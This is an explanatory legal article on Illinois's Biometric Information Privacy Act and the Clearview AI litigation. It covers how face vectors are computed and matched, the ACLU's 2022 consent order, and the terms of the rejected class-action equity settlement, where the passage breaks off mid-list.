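# Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, the Clearview AI cases, and models trained on scraped photographs

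## The Illinois biometric law and how a face search engine works

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is a 2008 state law on how private companies handle fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell people in writing what it is taking and why, and get their written consent. People can sue a company that does not. Clearview AI, a New York company, sells government agencies a search engine for faces, which it built by scraping (automatically copying) billions of photographs from public websites without asking the people in them. The lawsuits that followed applied BIPA, which was written with fingerprint readers at shop counters in mind, to pictures from the open web. Developers of image models, which generate, edit or describe pictures, also train on scraped photographs of people, so the Clearview cases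 are an obvious place to look for the law that governs them. How far the cases apply to these developers depends on the wording of the statute and on what exactly Clearview does to a photograph.

### Why Illinois passed the law

The immediate cause of the act was the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch. According to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008), Kathleen Ryg, who sponsored the bill in the House, told members on May 30, 2008, that the company ran the largest fingerprint scan system in Illinois, used at Jewel-Osco, Cub Foods, Shell and other chains. It had filed for bankruptcy and stopped verifying fingerprints in March, she said, and a California court had just approved the sale of its database. Thousands of shoppers were wondering what would become of their biometric and financial data. Nobody spoke against the bill, and it passed 113 to 0. The Senate had already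 passed a version 58 to 0, according to the legislative history in Plural's *SB 2400* (2008), and the governor signed the act on October 3.

In section 5 of the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), the Illinois General Assembly reasoned that a person whose fingerprint leaks "has no recourse" because, unlike a social security number, a fingerprint cannot be replaced. The findings mention grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias, but not photographs or the internet. The legislature also acknowledged that nobody yet knew the full ramifications of the technology.

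The bill's first version covered public agencies as well as companies. A House amendment removed the agencies, and Ryg promised a study committee on government use instead. Police departments therefore never came under the act, which benefits Clearview AI, whose customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

### What counts as biometric

Section 10 sets the law's scope with two linked definitions. It defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand ...", and that list is exhaustive. The section then excludes many things, including writing samples, signatures, photographs, demographic data, tattoo descriptions, physical descriptions such as height or eye color, X-rays and other medical images, and information that a health care provider captures from a patient.

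Biometric information is the wider category. It covers information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual", however someone captures, converts, stores or shares it. The definition excludes information derived from any item that does not count as a biometric identifier under the law's list of exclusions.

These two definitions work well enough together for a fingerprint reader, but not for photographs. A company that computes facial measurements from a photograph can argue that it holds only information derived from an excluded item. The person in the photograph can answer that the measurements are themselves a scan of face geometry, wherever the face came from. Courts have mostly preferred the second reading. The phrase "used to identify" also appears only in the definition of biometric information, not in the definition of biometric identifier. A company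 that measures faces without trying to identify them will want that phrase to apply to both.

The act defines a "private entity" as any individual, company or other group except state and local government agencies and Illinois courts. A "written release" is informed written consent or, in employment, a release the employee signs as a condition of the job. An August 2024 amendment added electronic signatures to the definition of "written release".

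### The five duties

Section 15 contains the law's operative rules. Four of its five subsections apply to any private entity "in possession of" biometric identifiers or information, and subsection (b) governs how private entities obtain them.

Subsection (a) requires a company to have a public written policy with a retention schedule and guidelines for permanently destroying biometric data. The company must destroy the data once it has achieved its purpose for collecting them, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.

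Most of the argument about scraping concerns subsection (b), the consent rule. Before a private entity may collect, buy or "otherwise obtain" someone's identifier or information, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data. It must also state in writing the specific purpose and how long it will collect, store and use the data, and receive a written release from the person or an authorized representative. Because the entity must do this first, it cannot ask for consent afterwards. An opt-out form does not comply either, because the law requires a signed release from everyone whose data is collected.

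Subsection (c) forbids a company to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from biometric data in its possession. It contains no exception for consent.

Under subsection (d), disclosure is lawful only if the person consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the person asked for, or a federal, state or municipal law, or a valid warrant or subpoena, requires it.

Subsection (e) requires a company to protect biometric data with the reasonable care usual in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers, PINs and social security numbers.

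### Who can sue, and whom the act leaves alone

Section 20 lets "any person aggrieved by a violation" sue in state court or bring a supplemental claim in federal court. The act does not define "aggrieved", and it assigns no agency to enforce it, so enforcement depends on private lawsuits. A plaintiff who wins can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The plaintiff can also recover lawyers' fees and, if the court sees fit, obtain an injunction. Since 2024, repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method has counted as one violation.

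Section 25 lists the exemptions. The act does not affect the use of biometric data as evidence in court. Medical privacy law and the Illinois statute that licenses private detectives, security firms and fingerprint vendors take precedence over it. It does not apply to financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a banking law with its own privacy rules. It also exempts contractors, subcontractors and agents of state and local government bodies "when working for" them. That exemption might cover a company that runs searches for the Chicago police. It does not mention federal agencies, and because it applies only while the contractor is working for the government, it is unclear whether it covers a database that the company built beforehand on its own account.

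### From a face to a list of numbers

In modern face matching, a neural network takes in the pixels of a face and outputs a list of numbers, called a facial vector. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. It does not work from a fixed set of measurements, such as the gap between the eyes, as the term "face geometry" suggests.

Three Google engineers described an influential way of doing this: Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on between 100 and 200 million face pictures of about 8 million people. The training works on three pictures at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Write d for the squared distance between two vectors: subtract them number by number, square each difference, and add up the squares. The training adjusts the network until, for as many triples as possible,

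d(person, same person) + 0.2 < d(person, somebody else)

The 0.2 is a safety margin. The network turns each face into 128 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which puts every distance between 0 (identical) and 4 (opposite). On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, the system was right 99.63% of the time. The engineers also tested it on people who did not appear in the training pictures. A face search engine needs this ability because it has to handle strangers. Adding a person to the database takes one photograph and one pass through the network, without retraining.

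A toy version with three numbers per face shows the matching step. Suppose someone uploads a new photograph of a woman, and the network turns it into (0.60, 0.80, 0.00). The database holds four older pictures:

| Stored photograph | Vector | Squared distance from the new one |
|---|---|---|
| The same woman at a wedding | (0.80, 0.60, 0.00) | 0.08 |
| The same woman, blurred, in a crowd | (0.48, 0.64, 0.60) | 0.40 |
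| A stranger who resembles her | (0.00, 0.60, −0.80) | 1.04 |
| A man who looks nothing like her | (−0.80, 0.00, 0.60) | 2.96 |

For the wedding picture the sum is (0.60 − 0.80)² + (0.80 − 0.60)² + (0.00 − 0.00)², or 0.04 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.08. The system reports a match only if the distance is within a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly returns only the wedding and crowd pictures. At 0.2 it misses the crowd picture. At 1.1 it also returns the stranger's picture, and the person searching may mistake the stranger for the woman.

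A distance threshold applies only to the network it was set for. Schroff and colleagues could sort their example pairs correctly with a squared-distance threshold of 1.1. *Implementation of Robust Face Recognition System Using Live Video Feed* (2018), which used five-number vectors and unsquared distances, reported distances under 1.00 for the same person and over 3.00 for different people.

A threshold that suits one set of conditions can also be wrong for another. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) worked with mugshot-quality photographs of 12,926 men. They set a threshold under good conditions, then degraded the search photographs to as little as 14 by 14 pixels. As quality fell, the share of men in the database whom the system recognized dropped below 2%, while it still rejected nearly everyone who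 was not in the database. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database, because a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) cites tests on databases of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which the chance of the right person ranking first fell steadily with the logarithm of the database's size. Clearview's database is vastly larger than any of these.

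### Inside Clearview's system

The most detailed account of Clearview's product comes from a British case. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and Clearview appealed. The First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023) explained step by step how the system works and found for the company on jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) overturned the ruling on jurisdiction but kept the findings of fact, subject to a qualification. Clearview has since won permission to take the legal questions to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

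The facts come largely from Clearview's general counsel, Thomas Mulcaire, who had no qualifications in computing, and the regulator called no witnesses. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) also bases its technical description on what Clearview told the investigators. The two accounts agree on the main steps and their order.

1. **Scraping.** Automated programs visit public websites and copy the images they find, with or without faces. With each image they save its web address, any caption, the link to the social media profile it came from, and the name and description on that profile. They do not get past passwords.
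2. **Finding faces.** The system separates images that contain a face from those that do not, and discards the rest.
3. **Computing the vector.** A neural network turns each face into 512 numbers, on the Canadian account.
4. **Storing.** The photographs, the vectors and the accompanying text go into three separate databases, and a shared identifier ties the entries together. The vector database keeps similar faces near one another, which speeds up searching.
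5. **Searching.** A customer uploads a photograph, which the company calls a probe image. The network computes its vector and compares it with the stored ones.
6. **Returning matches.** The customer sees up to 120 thumbnails in order of similarity, with a green circle for a very close likeness and an amber one for a weaker likeness. Each thumbnail leads to the page where Clearview found the picture. If no stored face is similar enough, the search returns nothing.

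The system never names the person in the probe image. Clearview tells customers in its terms to treat the results as leads and to confirm an identity by other means. In practice, the links provide most of the information needed to identify the person. The First-tier Tribunal listed what a customer could infer from sample searches: the person's name, partner, children, friends, job, home area and drinking habits, and whether the police had ever arrested them.

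Clearview told the Canadian investigators that its crawler obeyed robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers to keep out. The First-tier Tribunal found that the in-house crawler did, but that contractors' scrapers aimed at particular sites ignored the file. Clearview also told the investigators that it kept no information about names, but according to the tribunal, its scrapers copied profile names. The two accounts are about two years apart, so the practice may have changed in between.

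The Canadian commissioners counted over three billion images in Clearview's database. By October 2022 the estimate was over 20 billion, and the tribunal heard that the database was growing by about 75 million images a day.

### Which duty each step engages

Section 15 does not apply equally to every step in the sequence. The right-hand column is correct only if a facial vector is a scan of face geometry, which Clearview's opponents had to establish.

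| Step | Duty under section 15 |
|---|---|
| Copying a photograph and its web address | None, since section 10 excludes photographs |
| Finding a face in it | Doubtful; the output is only that a face is there |
| Computing the vector | (b): notice and written release beforehand |
| Storing the vector | (a): public policy and destruction; (e): security |
| Computing a vector from the probe image | (b) again, for whoever is in that picture |
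| Selling access to the search | (c): no sale or profit |
| Returning matches with links | (d), if matches disclose biometric data |

The first and third rows matter most. A company that only scraped and stored photographs would hold nothing that BIPA covers, even if many people objected. The duty to get consent arises when software turns a photograph into a vector, and the person pictured takes no part in that step and has no sign that it has happened. The Canadian commissioners found that Clearview did not try to get consent. Its position was that public photographs need none.

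The storage limits in subsection (a) are hard to apply to Clearview. The three-year limit runs from a person's last interaction with the company, and most people in Clearview's database have never interacted with it. The other limit is the end of the purpose for which the company collected the data, but a search engine's purpose has no natural end. Clearview told the Canadian investigators that it kept scraped images indefinitely.

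The claims in the last two rows are less clear-cut than they look. Clearview sells the use of its vectors but not the vectors themselves, so the claim under (c) depends on the words "otherwise profit". A customer who runs a search receives photographs and links, which the act does not cover. The claim under (d) therefore requires that a list of pictures ranked by facial similarity itself count as information based on a face scan and used to identify someone. That reading of section 10 seems right, since the ranking exists only because of the vectors, but the claim under (b) does not need this extra step.

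Under the text of subsection (b), a company that takes a face scan without a release is in breach whether or not its searches find the right person. Clearview's system scored above 99% on a US government test, though the Canadian commissioners doubted the reliability of the company's testing.

### The report that started the lawsuits

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz set up Clearview in 2017, and for its first years it worked almost unnoticed. On January 18, 2020, the New York Times published Kashmir Hill's investigation, *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, which described how the company began, how its technology worked and how police forces came to use it. DW's *US police departments using 'dystopian' face recognition app* (2020) relayed the news the same day, including that Clearview had been selling to local police for at least two years. Two days later, Tech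 Brew's *Clearview AI Is Running Facial Recognition on 3B+ Scraped Photos* (2020) listed the sources of the pictures as Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Instagram, Venmo and "millions of other websites".

Canadian regulators opened their investigations in February. In the United States, people began filing class actions, lawsuits on behalf of everyone in the same position, in federal courts in Illinois and New York. A judicial panel sent eleven of these cases to one judge in Chicago, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Seventh Circuit, 2026). The defendants included the company, its founders and one of its customers, the department store chain Macy's. Only the Illinois plaintiffs brought claims under BIPA. The others had to rely on older and vaguer law, such as unjust enrichment, the rule against keeping a gain made unfairly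 at another's expense. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organization, sued separately in an Illinois state court.

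## The ACLU's case against Clearview and what its settlement forbids

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in the Circuit Court of Cook County, the state trial court for Chicago, on May 28, 2020. It asked the court to order changes to how Clearview worked and sought no money beyond its legal costs. Two years later it accepted a settlement that barred most private customers from Clearview's search engine but did not stop the scraping.

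### Who sued, and for what

Five organizations joined the ACLU's *Complaint* (2020): its Illinois affiliate, the Illinois Public Interest Research Group, the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, the Sex Workers Outreach Project Chicago, and Mujeres Latinas en Acción, which serves Latinas in Chicago. They sued on behalf of their members and clients, many of whom could not safely sue for themselves. A woman hiding from an abuser might have had to reveal her new identity to sue, and an undocumented client of Mujeres would have risked deportation.

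The plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had captured more than three billion faceprints without telling the people in the pictures. They named four Illinois residents who had never heard from the company. One was the novelist Sara Paretsky, whose pictures are widely available online because of her book tours. Another, Kenneth Page, kept his Facebook account private, but his photograph sometimes appeared on his publicly visible profile page.

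They also described Clearview's customers, relying on BuzzFeed's reports about a leaked client list. People at 2,228 companies, police forces and other institutions had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 105 of the users were in Illinois. The Macon County sheriff's office had searched almost 2,000 times, the Naperville police about 1,700 times and the Chicago Cubs baseball team at least 15 times.

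The plaintiffs claimed that Clearview had violated subsection (b), which requires consent, and subsection (a), which requires a public retention policy. They asked the court to declare that Clearview had broken the law and to order it to destroy the face data it had collected unlawfully, publish a retention policy, and get written consent before scanning anyone else. An order to get consent would have ended the search engine, because Clearview has no way of reaching most of the people in its pictures.

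Clearview had already begun to restrict its service. Sophos' *Clearview AI won't sell vast faceprint collection to private companies* quoted a declaration Clearview's lawyer, Mulcaire, had made in another lawsuit a few weeks earlier. He stated that the company was cancelling every account that did not belong to a government body and every account belonging to an entity in Illinois. It also promised to avoid Illinois faces by skipping photos whose embedded data placed them in Illinois, photos uploaded from an Illinois internet address, and photos on pages with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in the title or web address.

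The ACLU considered these filters inadequate. Most social media sites strip location data from pictures before posting them, and many phones and cameras never record it. Internet addresses don't reliably show where someone is, and most web pages showing people from Illinois mention neither word. Clearview could also reverse any voluntary measure at any time. Shortly before its client list leaked, its chief executive, Ton-That, had said that the product was strictly for law enforcement.

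### The refusal to dismiss

On August 27, 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson denied Clearview's motion to dismiss the case. The company had argued that an Illinois court had no jurisdiction over it and that the complaint did not describe a violation of the law. She rejected its argument that BIPA does not cover faceprints, reasoning that it makes no difference whether the scan is of a photograph or a live person. According to JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021), the ruling left Clearview free to collect and republish public photographs and required notice and consent only for the faceprints.

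She also rejected the company's free-speech defense. She answered the objection that BIPA would damage Clearview's business by saying that the company had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints" without asking whether this was legal everywhere. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting the ACLU, quoted this passage and called the decision a significant victory for privacy.

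On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore let the case continue without deciding whether the ACLU's allegations were true. Clearview filed its answer on September 24, with a counterclaim under section 25(e), the exemption for government contractors. The parties settled before the judge ruled on the counterclaim.

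### Who may still search the database

On May 11, 2022, a judge of the Circuit Court of Cook County put the injunctions from the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* with Clearview into force. The judge did so in the *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc*. A consent order is a court order whose terms the parties have agreed to, so if Clearview disobeys, it could face court sanctions as well as a claim for breach of contract.

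Paragraph 1 of the agreement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals access, paid or free, to its database of facial vectors anywhere in the United States. It also bars access for government employees acting on their own behalf. Clearview may serve private customers only if an exemption in section 25 applies or if it complies with section 15, which requires notice and written consent. The second exception is of little use for a scraped database. Even a database of consenting people might not qualify, since section 15(c) forbids profiting from biometric data and has no exception for consent.

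The settlement exempts financial institutions, so Clearview could still provide the database to banks, according to a New York Times report quoted by Common Dreams (2022). Ton-That said the company had no plans to sell it to anyone but government agencies. Wells Fargo and Bank of America were both on the leaked client list.

Paragraph 2 is stricter but temporary. For five years, until May 11, 2027, Clearview may not give access to any state or local agency in Illinois, to those agencies' contractors or employees, or to any private entity in Illinois, even if an exemption applies or Clearview has the consent that section 15 requires. The ban does not cover federal agencies, including their offices in Illinois.

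| Customer | Until May 11, 2027 | After that date |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency, in any state | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police department outside Illinois | Allowed | Allowed |
| Police department in Illinois | Barred | Allowed |
| Exempt bank outside Illinois | Allowed | Allowed |
| Exempt bank in Illinois | Barred | Allowed |
| Department store outside Illinois | Barred without consent under section 15 | Barred without consent under section 15 |
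| Department store in Illinois | Barred, even with consent | Barred without consent under section 15 |
| Police officer using a personal account | Barred | Barred |

"Allowed" in the table means only that the settlement does not prohibit the practice. Another law, or a claim by someone who did not sign the settlement, might still prevent it.

Under paragraph 1, the permanent ban "will no longer be applicable" once a material change in BIPA or in other federal, state or local law would permit Clearview to serve private customers. Clearview may then ask the court to dissolve the injunction, and the plaintiffs may oppose the request. The wording leaves unclear whether the ban lapses automatically or only when the judge agrees, and whether a permissive new law in one state would end the ban nationwide. A federal statute that overrode state biometric laws would be the clearest trigger. The 2024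 amendments to BIPA probably did not end the ban, because they changed the form of consent and how violations are counted but not who may have the data.

### What the settlement leaves alone

The injunction restricts access to one product. It does not forbid Clearview to scrape photographs, compute new vectors from them or train a neural network on them. The plaintiffs had asked that Clearview obtain consent before every new scan and publish a retention policy, but the agreement requires neither. Paragraph 3 places "no restrictions on Clearview's ability to contract with third parties" beyond the bans in paragraphs 1 and 2. It also permits internal uses of the database, such as testing, that result from government work.

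The face-matching software is outside the ban too. Clearview can license its algorithm to a company that supplies its own collection of faces, as it advertised in its press release on the settlement. This matters for image models because the plaintiffs targeted a database of faceprints, and the agreement does not mention the neural network that produces them. The plaintiffs did not ask for an order to destroy a model.

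Paragraph 6 requires Clearview to delete every vector that existed before it stopped serving private customers, but allows it to make the vectors again while it is exempt from BIPA or in compliance with it. The paragraph also records the plaintiffs' understanding that Clearview would do so or already had. It does not cover the photographs, so Clearview can re-create a vector by running the photograph through the network again. The deletion still had a legal purpose, because the old vectors dated from a time when Clearview was selling to department stores and could not easily claim to be a government contractor.

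Clearview also could not delete the old vectors at once, because it had to preserve evidence for the other lawsuits. It promised to stop using them within 14 days of the order and to delete them within 14 days of no longer having to preserve them. The class action is still unsettled because a federal appeals court threw out the deal that would have ended it, according to Bilyk (2026), *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*. The old vectors therefore probably still exist, unused, more than four years after the order.

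### The government-contractor exemption

Whether Clearview can rebuild its database depends on the contractor exemption in section 25(e), which applies only while the company is working for a state or local body. In paragraph 6, Clearview "represents" that it operates under an exemption. The plaintiffs did not concede this, and according to the agreement's opening recitals, they dispute the counterclaim.

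Lawyers in the federal cases also disputed whether Clearview was exempt. Clearview's brief, on the court-records site Docket Alarm, opens its argument with the exemption. The plaintiffs' lawyers answered in another brief on the site that Clearview was not exempt (Docket Alarm, 2021).

The argument for Clearview is that police searches require a database, so building one is part of the work a police department pays for. That is persuasive for a single search, where an officer uploads a picture and Clearview processes it on the department's behalf. It is much weaker for the billions of stored faces, which Clearview scans on its own initiative before any agency has asked about the people in them. Clearview also uses the same vectors for every customer, including federal agencies, which section 25(e) does not mention. If the exemption covered the whole database, a company could scan the entire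 web without consent because it had a contract with one sheriff.

The settlement also complicates the exemption for government work. In an Illinois statute, "State agency" may well mean only an agency of Illinois, and paragraph 2 bars Clearview from working for any Illinois agency until 2027. On that reading, the company has had no exempt government customer during the five-year ban, and it needed consent for the vectors it made in that time. The plaintiffs cannot bring this claim because they promised not to sue.

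### The opt-out and the Illinois filter

Under paragraph 7, Clearview must keep an online form that lets Illinois residents remove themselves from search results, including those from police searches. A person, or a child's parent, uploads a photograph, which Clearview uses to block any results that show that person and, as far as it can, to avoid collecting more pictures of them. To recognize a face it is supposed to hide, Clearview has to compute a vector from the uploaded picture, and presumably has to keep that vector. Under the agreement, Clearview may use these pictures only for the opt-out and to meet its duty to hand over evidence in lawsuits.

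Clearview paid $50,000 for internet advertisements about the form. *Illinois Residents*, a notice from the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, explains in English and Spanish how to use the form. Clearview must maintain the form indefinitely, though a material change in the law could alter that duty.

People in some other states have similar forms under those states' general consumer privacy laws, not under the settlement. California's form is older than the ACLU's suit. The ACLU cited a reporter who used it in early 2020 to get her own file, which contained pictures from as far back as 2004, some from web pages that no longer worked. The California Attorney General's *Data Broker Registration for Clearview AI, Inc* (2020) links to a request form for Californians.

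The *Clearview AI opt out guide* from DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal, lists six states that appear on Clearview's request page: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Utah and Virginia. A reporter for the Virginia public radio station WMRA (2024) tried the Virginia form and found the process straightforward but slow. *Clearview AI Cover Letter and Report* (2023), a complaint to California officials from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, asserts that Clearview cannot comply at all with the state's right to opt out.

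Paragraph 8 requires Clearview to keep its Illinois photo filter for five years. Clearview must exclude from its search results any photograph with a geotag or other embedded data placing it in Illinois. The ACLU had dismissed essentially the same measure in its complaint because most websites remove such data. The filter gives almost no protection to someone in Chicago whose friends post pictures of her on social media, so she has to use the form.

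### Money, promises and who can enforce them

Clearview agreed to pay $250,000 toward the plaintiffs' legal fees, in four installments over a year. Including the advertising money, the case cost Clearview $300,000 plus its own legal fees. National Law Review's *Facial Recognition*, an analysis by practicing lawyers, pointed out that almost no money would change hands, and called the result "Policy by Consent Decree". The settlement did not cover the class actions.

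In return, the plaintiffs released all their past claims about Clearview's face data (paragraph 4) and promised not to sue over the same business practices in future, as long as Clearview keeps to the settlement (paragraph 5). Because of that promise, the ACLU cannot bring a new BIPA case if the Naperville police go back to Clearview when the Illinois ban ends in May 2027. It may ask the judge to lift the promise only if the ban has expired and a material change in the law prohibits or limits sales to Illinois agencies. The realistic way to keep Clearview away from the Illinois police is therefore through the state legislature.

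Only the parties can enforce the settlement, so an Illinois resident whose opt-out request Clearview ignores cannot ask Judge Meyerson's court to enforce paragraph 7. She would have to persuade one of the six organizations to act, or sue under BIPA herself. Clearview waived any objection to the organizations' standing to enforce the settlement, and the terms bind anyone who takes over the company.

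### Both sides claimed a win

The ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies* presented the deal as making the company comply with Illinois law nationwide. It stressed the end of the free trials that Clearview had offered individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, argued that Clearview could no longer profit from people's biometric identifiers without restriction.

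Floyd Abrams, a First Amendment lawyer who represented Clearview, described the settlement very differently. He said in Clearview AI's press release that it "does not require any material change in the company's business model". Clearview was not serving the Illinois police at the time and had only agreed to continue not serving them. Abrams's colleague Lee Wolosky called the settlement "a huge win".

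Abrams was right that the order changed little in May 2022. Clearview had told a court two years earlier that it was dropping its private and Illinois customers, and the order mostly held it to that. But the change is large compared with 2019, when department stores, casinos and billionaires could search the database. The order keeps Clearview out of a market it had actively pursued, even if new management takes over.

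Each side also claimed more than it had won. Clearview said in its release that the settlement confirmed, with the court's endorsement, that the company complied with the law, but the judge had made no such finding. The ACLU said in its headline that the settlement ensures Clearview complies, but the company still has no consent from the people in its database. Whether it needs consent depends on an exemption that the plaintiffs disputed and the court never ruled on.

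### Weight in other courts

The case is weak precedent. Clearview admitted nothing, and the Circuit Court of Cook County stated in its order that it was making "no final determination on the merits". The same order dismisses the case "on the merits and with prejudice", which means that the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again, not that the judge decided who was right. A consent order also binds only those who agreed to it, so this one imposes no duties on other companies that train image models on scraped photographs.

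The August 2021 ruling is more useful to other courts than the settlement, because the judge gave reasons. Lawyers can cite it for the idea that a scan of a photograph counts as a scan of a face. But it is an interim decision by a trial judge, who could have revisited it herself. Other courts in Illinois and elsewhere need not follow it, and will give it weight only as far as they find its reasoning persuasive. The settlement is more useful to negotiators, who can copy its access ban without having to prove anything about BIPA.

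### Since 2022

There is no public sign of a dispute over compliance. As of early December 2026, the filings on the ACLU's case page end with the consent order. DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), an entry in George Washington University's database of AI lawsuits, also dates the latest activity to May 11, 2022.

Clearview has continued to do business with government agencies. In July 2026, Tim Cushing wrote on the technology blog Techdirt that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, was spending money on Clearview. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the product months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

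Under the settlement, an ICE officer in Chicago can search for a face in Clearview today, but the city's police cannot. Mujeres Latinas en Acción went to court to protect undocumented women. The main defense the settlement offers these women against such a search is an opt-out form, which requires them to send a photograph to Clearview, an ICE supplier.

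## The nationwide class action and the rejected equity settlement

Unlike the ACLU, the class-action plaintiffs asked for damages, and they sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not have paid a judgment on that scale, so in 2024 the two sides agreed to give the class the value of almost a quarter of the company. A federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement in 2025, but an appeals court rejected it in July 2026 because no one had negotiated on behalf of the class members who stood to get the least.

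### Sixteen claims

The law firm Loevy & Loevy, later lead counsel for the class, filed the first federal case on January 22, 2020, four days after the New York Times report. By the summer of 2021, all eleven cases were before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, and the plaintiffs had merged them into one complaint with sixteen counts. Her opinion approving the settlement, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, reviews the claims group by group.

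| Group | Claims | What the plaintiffs could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois residents | Seven counts under BIPA | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if higher; an injunction; legal fees |
| California residents | Unfair competition; commercial use of a person's likeness; the right of publicity; privacy under the state constitution | Up to $750 or actual damages for use of a likeness; an injunction on some counts |
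| New York residents | Use of a person's picture for trade without written consent | Actual damages; an injunction |
| Virginia residents | Use of a person's picture for trade without written consent; computer trespass | Damages, including punitive damages on the first claim; an injunction |
| Everyone in the database | Unjust enrichment; a declaration that Clearview broke the law | A share of Clearview's proceeds |

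Someone in Ohio or Texas had only the claims in the last row.

The plaintiffs also sued Macy's, both for its own use of Clearview and as a stand-in for other private companies that had used it for security. In August 2022 they tried to add AT&T, Walmart, Best Buy, Home Depot and two other companies. Judge Coleman refused because they had waited too long, according to the legal news service Law360.

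### The 2022 ruling

On February 14, 2022, Judge Coleman of the Northern District of Illinois ruled on Clearview's motion to dismiss *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. She kept the BIPA claims and most of the others. Like Judge Meyerson in the ACLU's case, she rejected Clearview's defenses based on free speech and on BIPA's exclusion for photographs.

Clearview also argued that BIPA did not cover its conduct because it did its scraping and built its database in New York. BIPA does not apply outside Illinois, so a violation must happen "primarily" and "substantially" in the state. The plaintiffs answered that they lived in Illinois, that Clearview had failed to notify them there, and that it had contracts with hundreds of Illinois entities. Judge Coleman found this enough to let the case continue, but she said that where the violation happened was a question of fact,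 best decided after both sides had exchanged evidence. The case never reached that stage. Any company that scrapes pictures of Illinois residents from servers elsewhere can still raise the same defense.

She also addressed subsection (c), BIPA's rule against profiting from biometric data. Clearview argued that the rule banned only selling the data, not running a business on biometric technology. She answered that Clearview profits from the data when customers pay to search its database. She did not decide whether the government-contractor exemption covered Rocky Mountain Data Analytics, an affiliate whose only customer was the Illinois Secretary of State, because Clearview's side raised the point too late, in a reply brief.

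Two of the claims under other states' laws failed. California's unfair competition law requires a loss of money or property, and Judge Coleman held that personal information is not property for that purpose. The New York unjust enrichment claim failed because the state's statute on the use of a person's picture displaced it.

Some of the claims Judge Coleman kept do not depend on face scans. The California constitutional claim does, because she located the privacy interest in the biometric data and not in the "mere photographs". The claims about using someone's likeness for profit concern the pictures themselves, as does the Virginia computer-trespass claim, which survived because the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had scraped websites in breach of their terms of service. A company that trains an image model on scraped portraits and never computes a facial vector could face claims of this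 kind even if BIPA did not reach it. When she later weighed the settlement, Judge Coleman pointed out that no court had yet entered judgment on such a theory in a case about face recognition.

### Why the class accepted a stake in Clearview

By October 2021 Clearview's database held about ten billion images, which put nearly anyone with a photograph online in the class. Meanwhile, the company's money from investors and government contracts had stopped coming in. The two sides hired a retired federal judge, Wayne Andersen, as mediator in 2022, but the plaintiffs insisted on a large payment and the talks failed.

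The two sides tried again to settle in February 2023. Andersen had become convinced that a win at trial might bring the class nothing. Clearview might run out of money before a trial ended, and in a bankruptcy, some of its lenders would be paid before the class because they held security over its technology. Both sides therefore began with the idea of giving the class a stake in the company, and they spent more than six months arguing over its size. The stake had to be large enough to compensate the class for its claims without scaring off the investors Clearview needed.

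None of the eight people who had represented the class agreed to the settlement. Their lawyer had left Loevy & Loevy and taken them with him as clients. The firm told the court that the representatives' lawyers had variously proposed an injunction with the cash going to legal fees, litigating until Clearview went bankrupt, and pursuing its customers. Loevy & Loevy replaced all eight with four new representatives in May 2024 and filed the settlement the next month.

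### The terms

The class would not have owned any shares. It would have held a right to a payment equal to 23% of Clearview as of September 6, 2023, which new investment would dilute in the same way as the founders' holdings. There were four ways to turn that right into money:

- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
- Clearview merges with another company or sells itself.
- A court-appointed settlement master, the retired magistrate judge Sidney Schenkier, sells the right to someone else.
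- The settlement master demands cash instead, equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since final approval. He would have had to do this by September 30, 2027.

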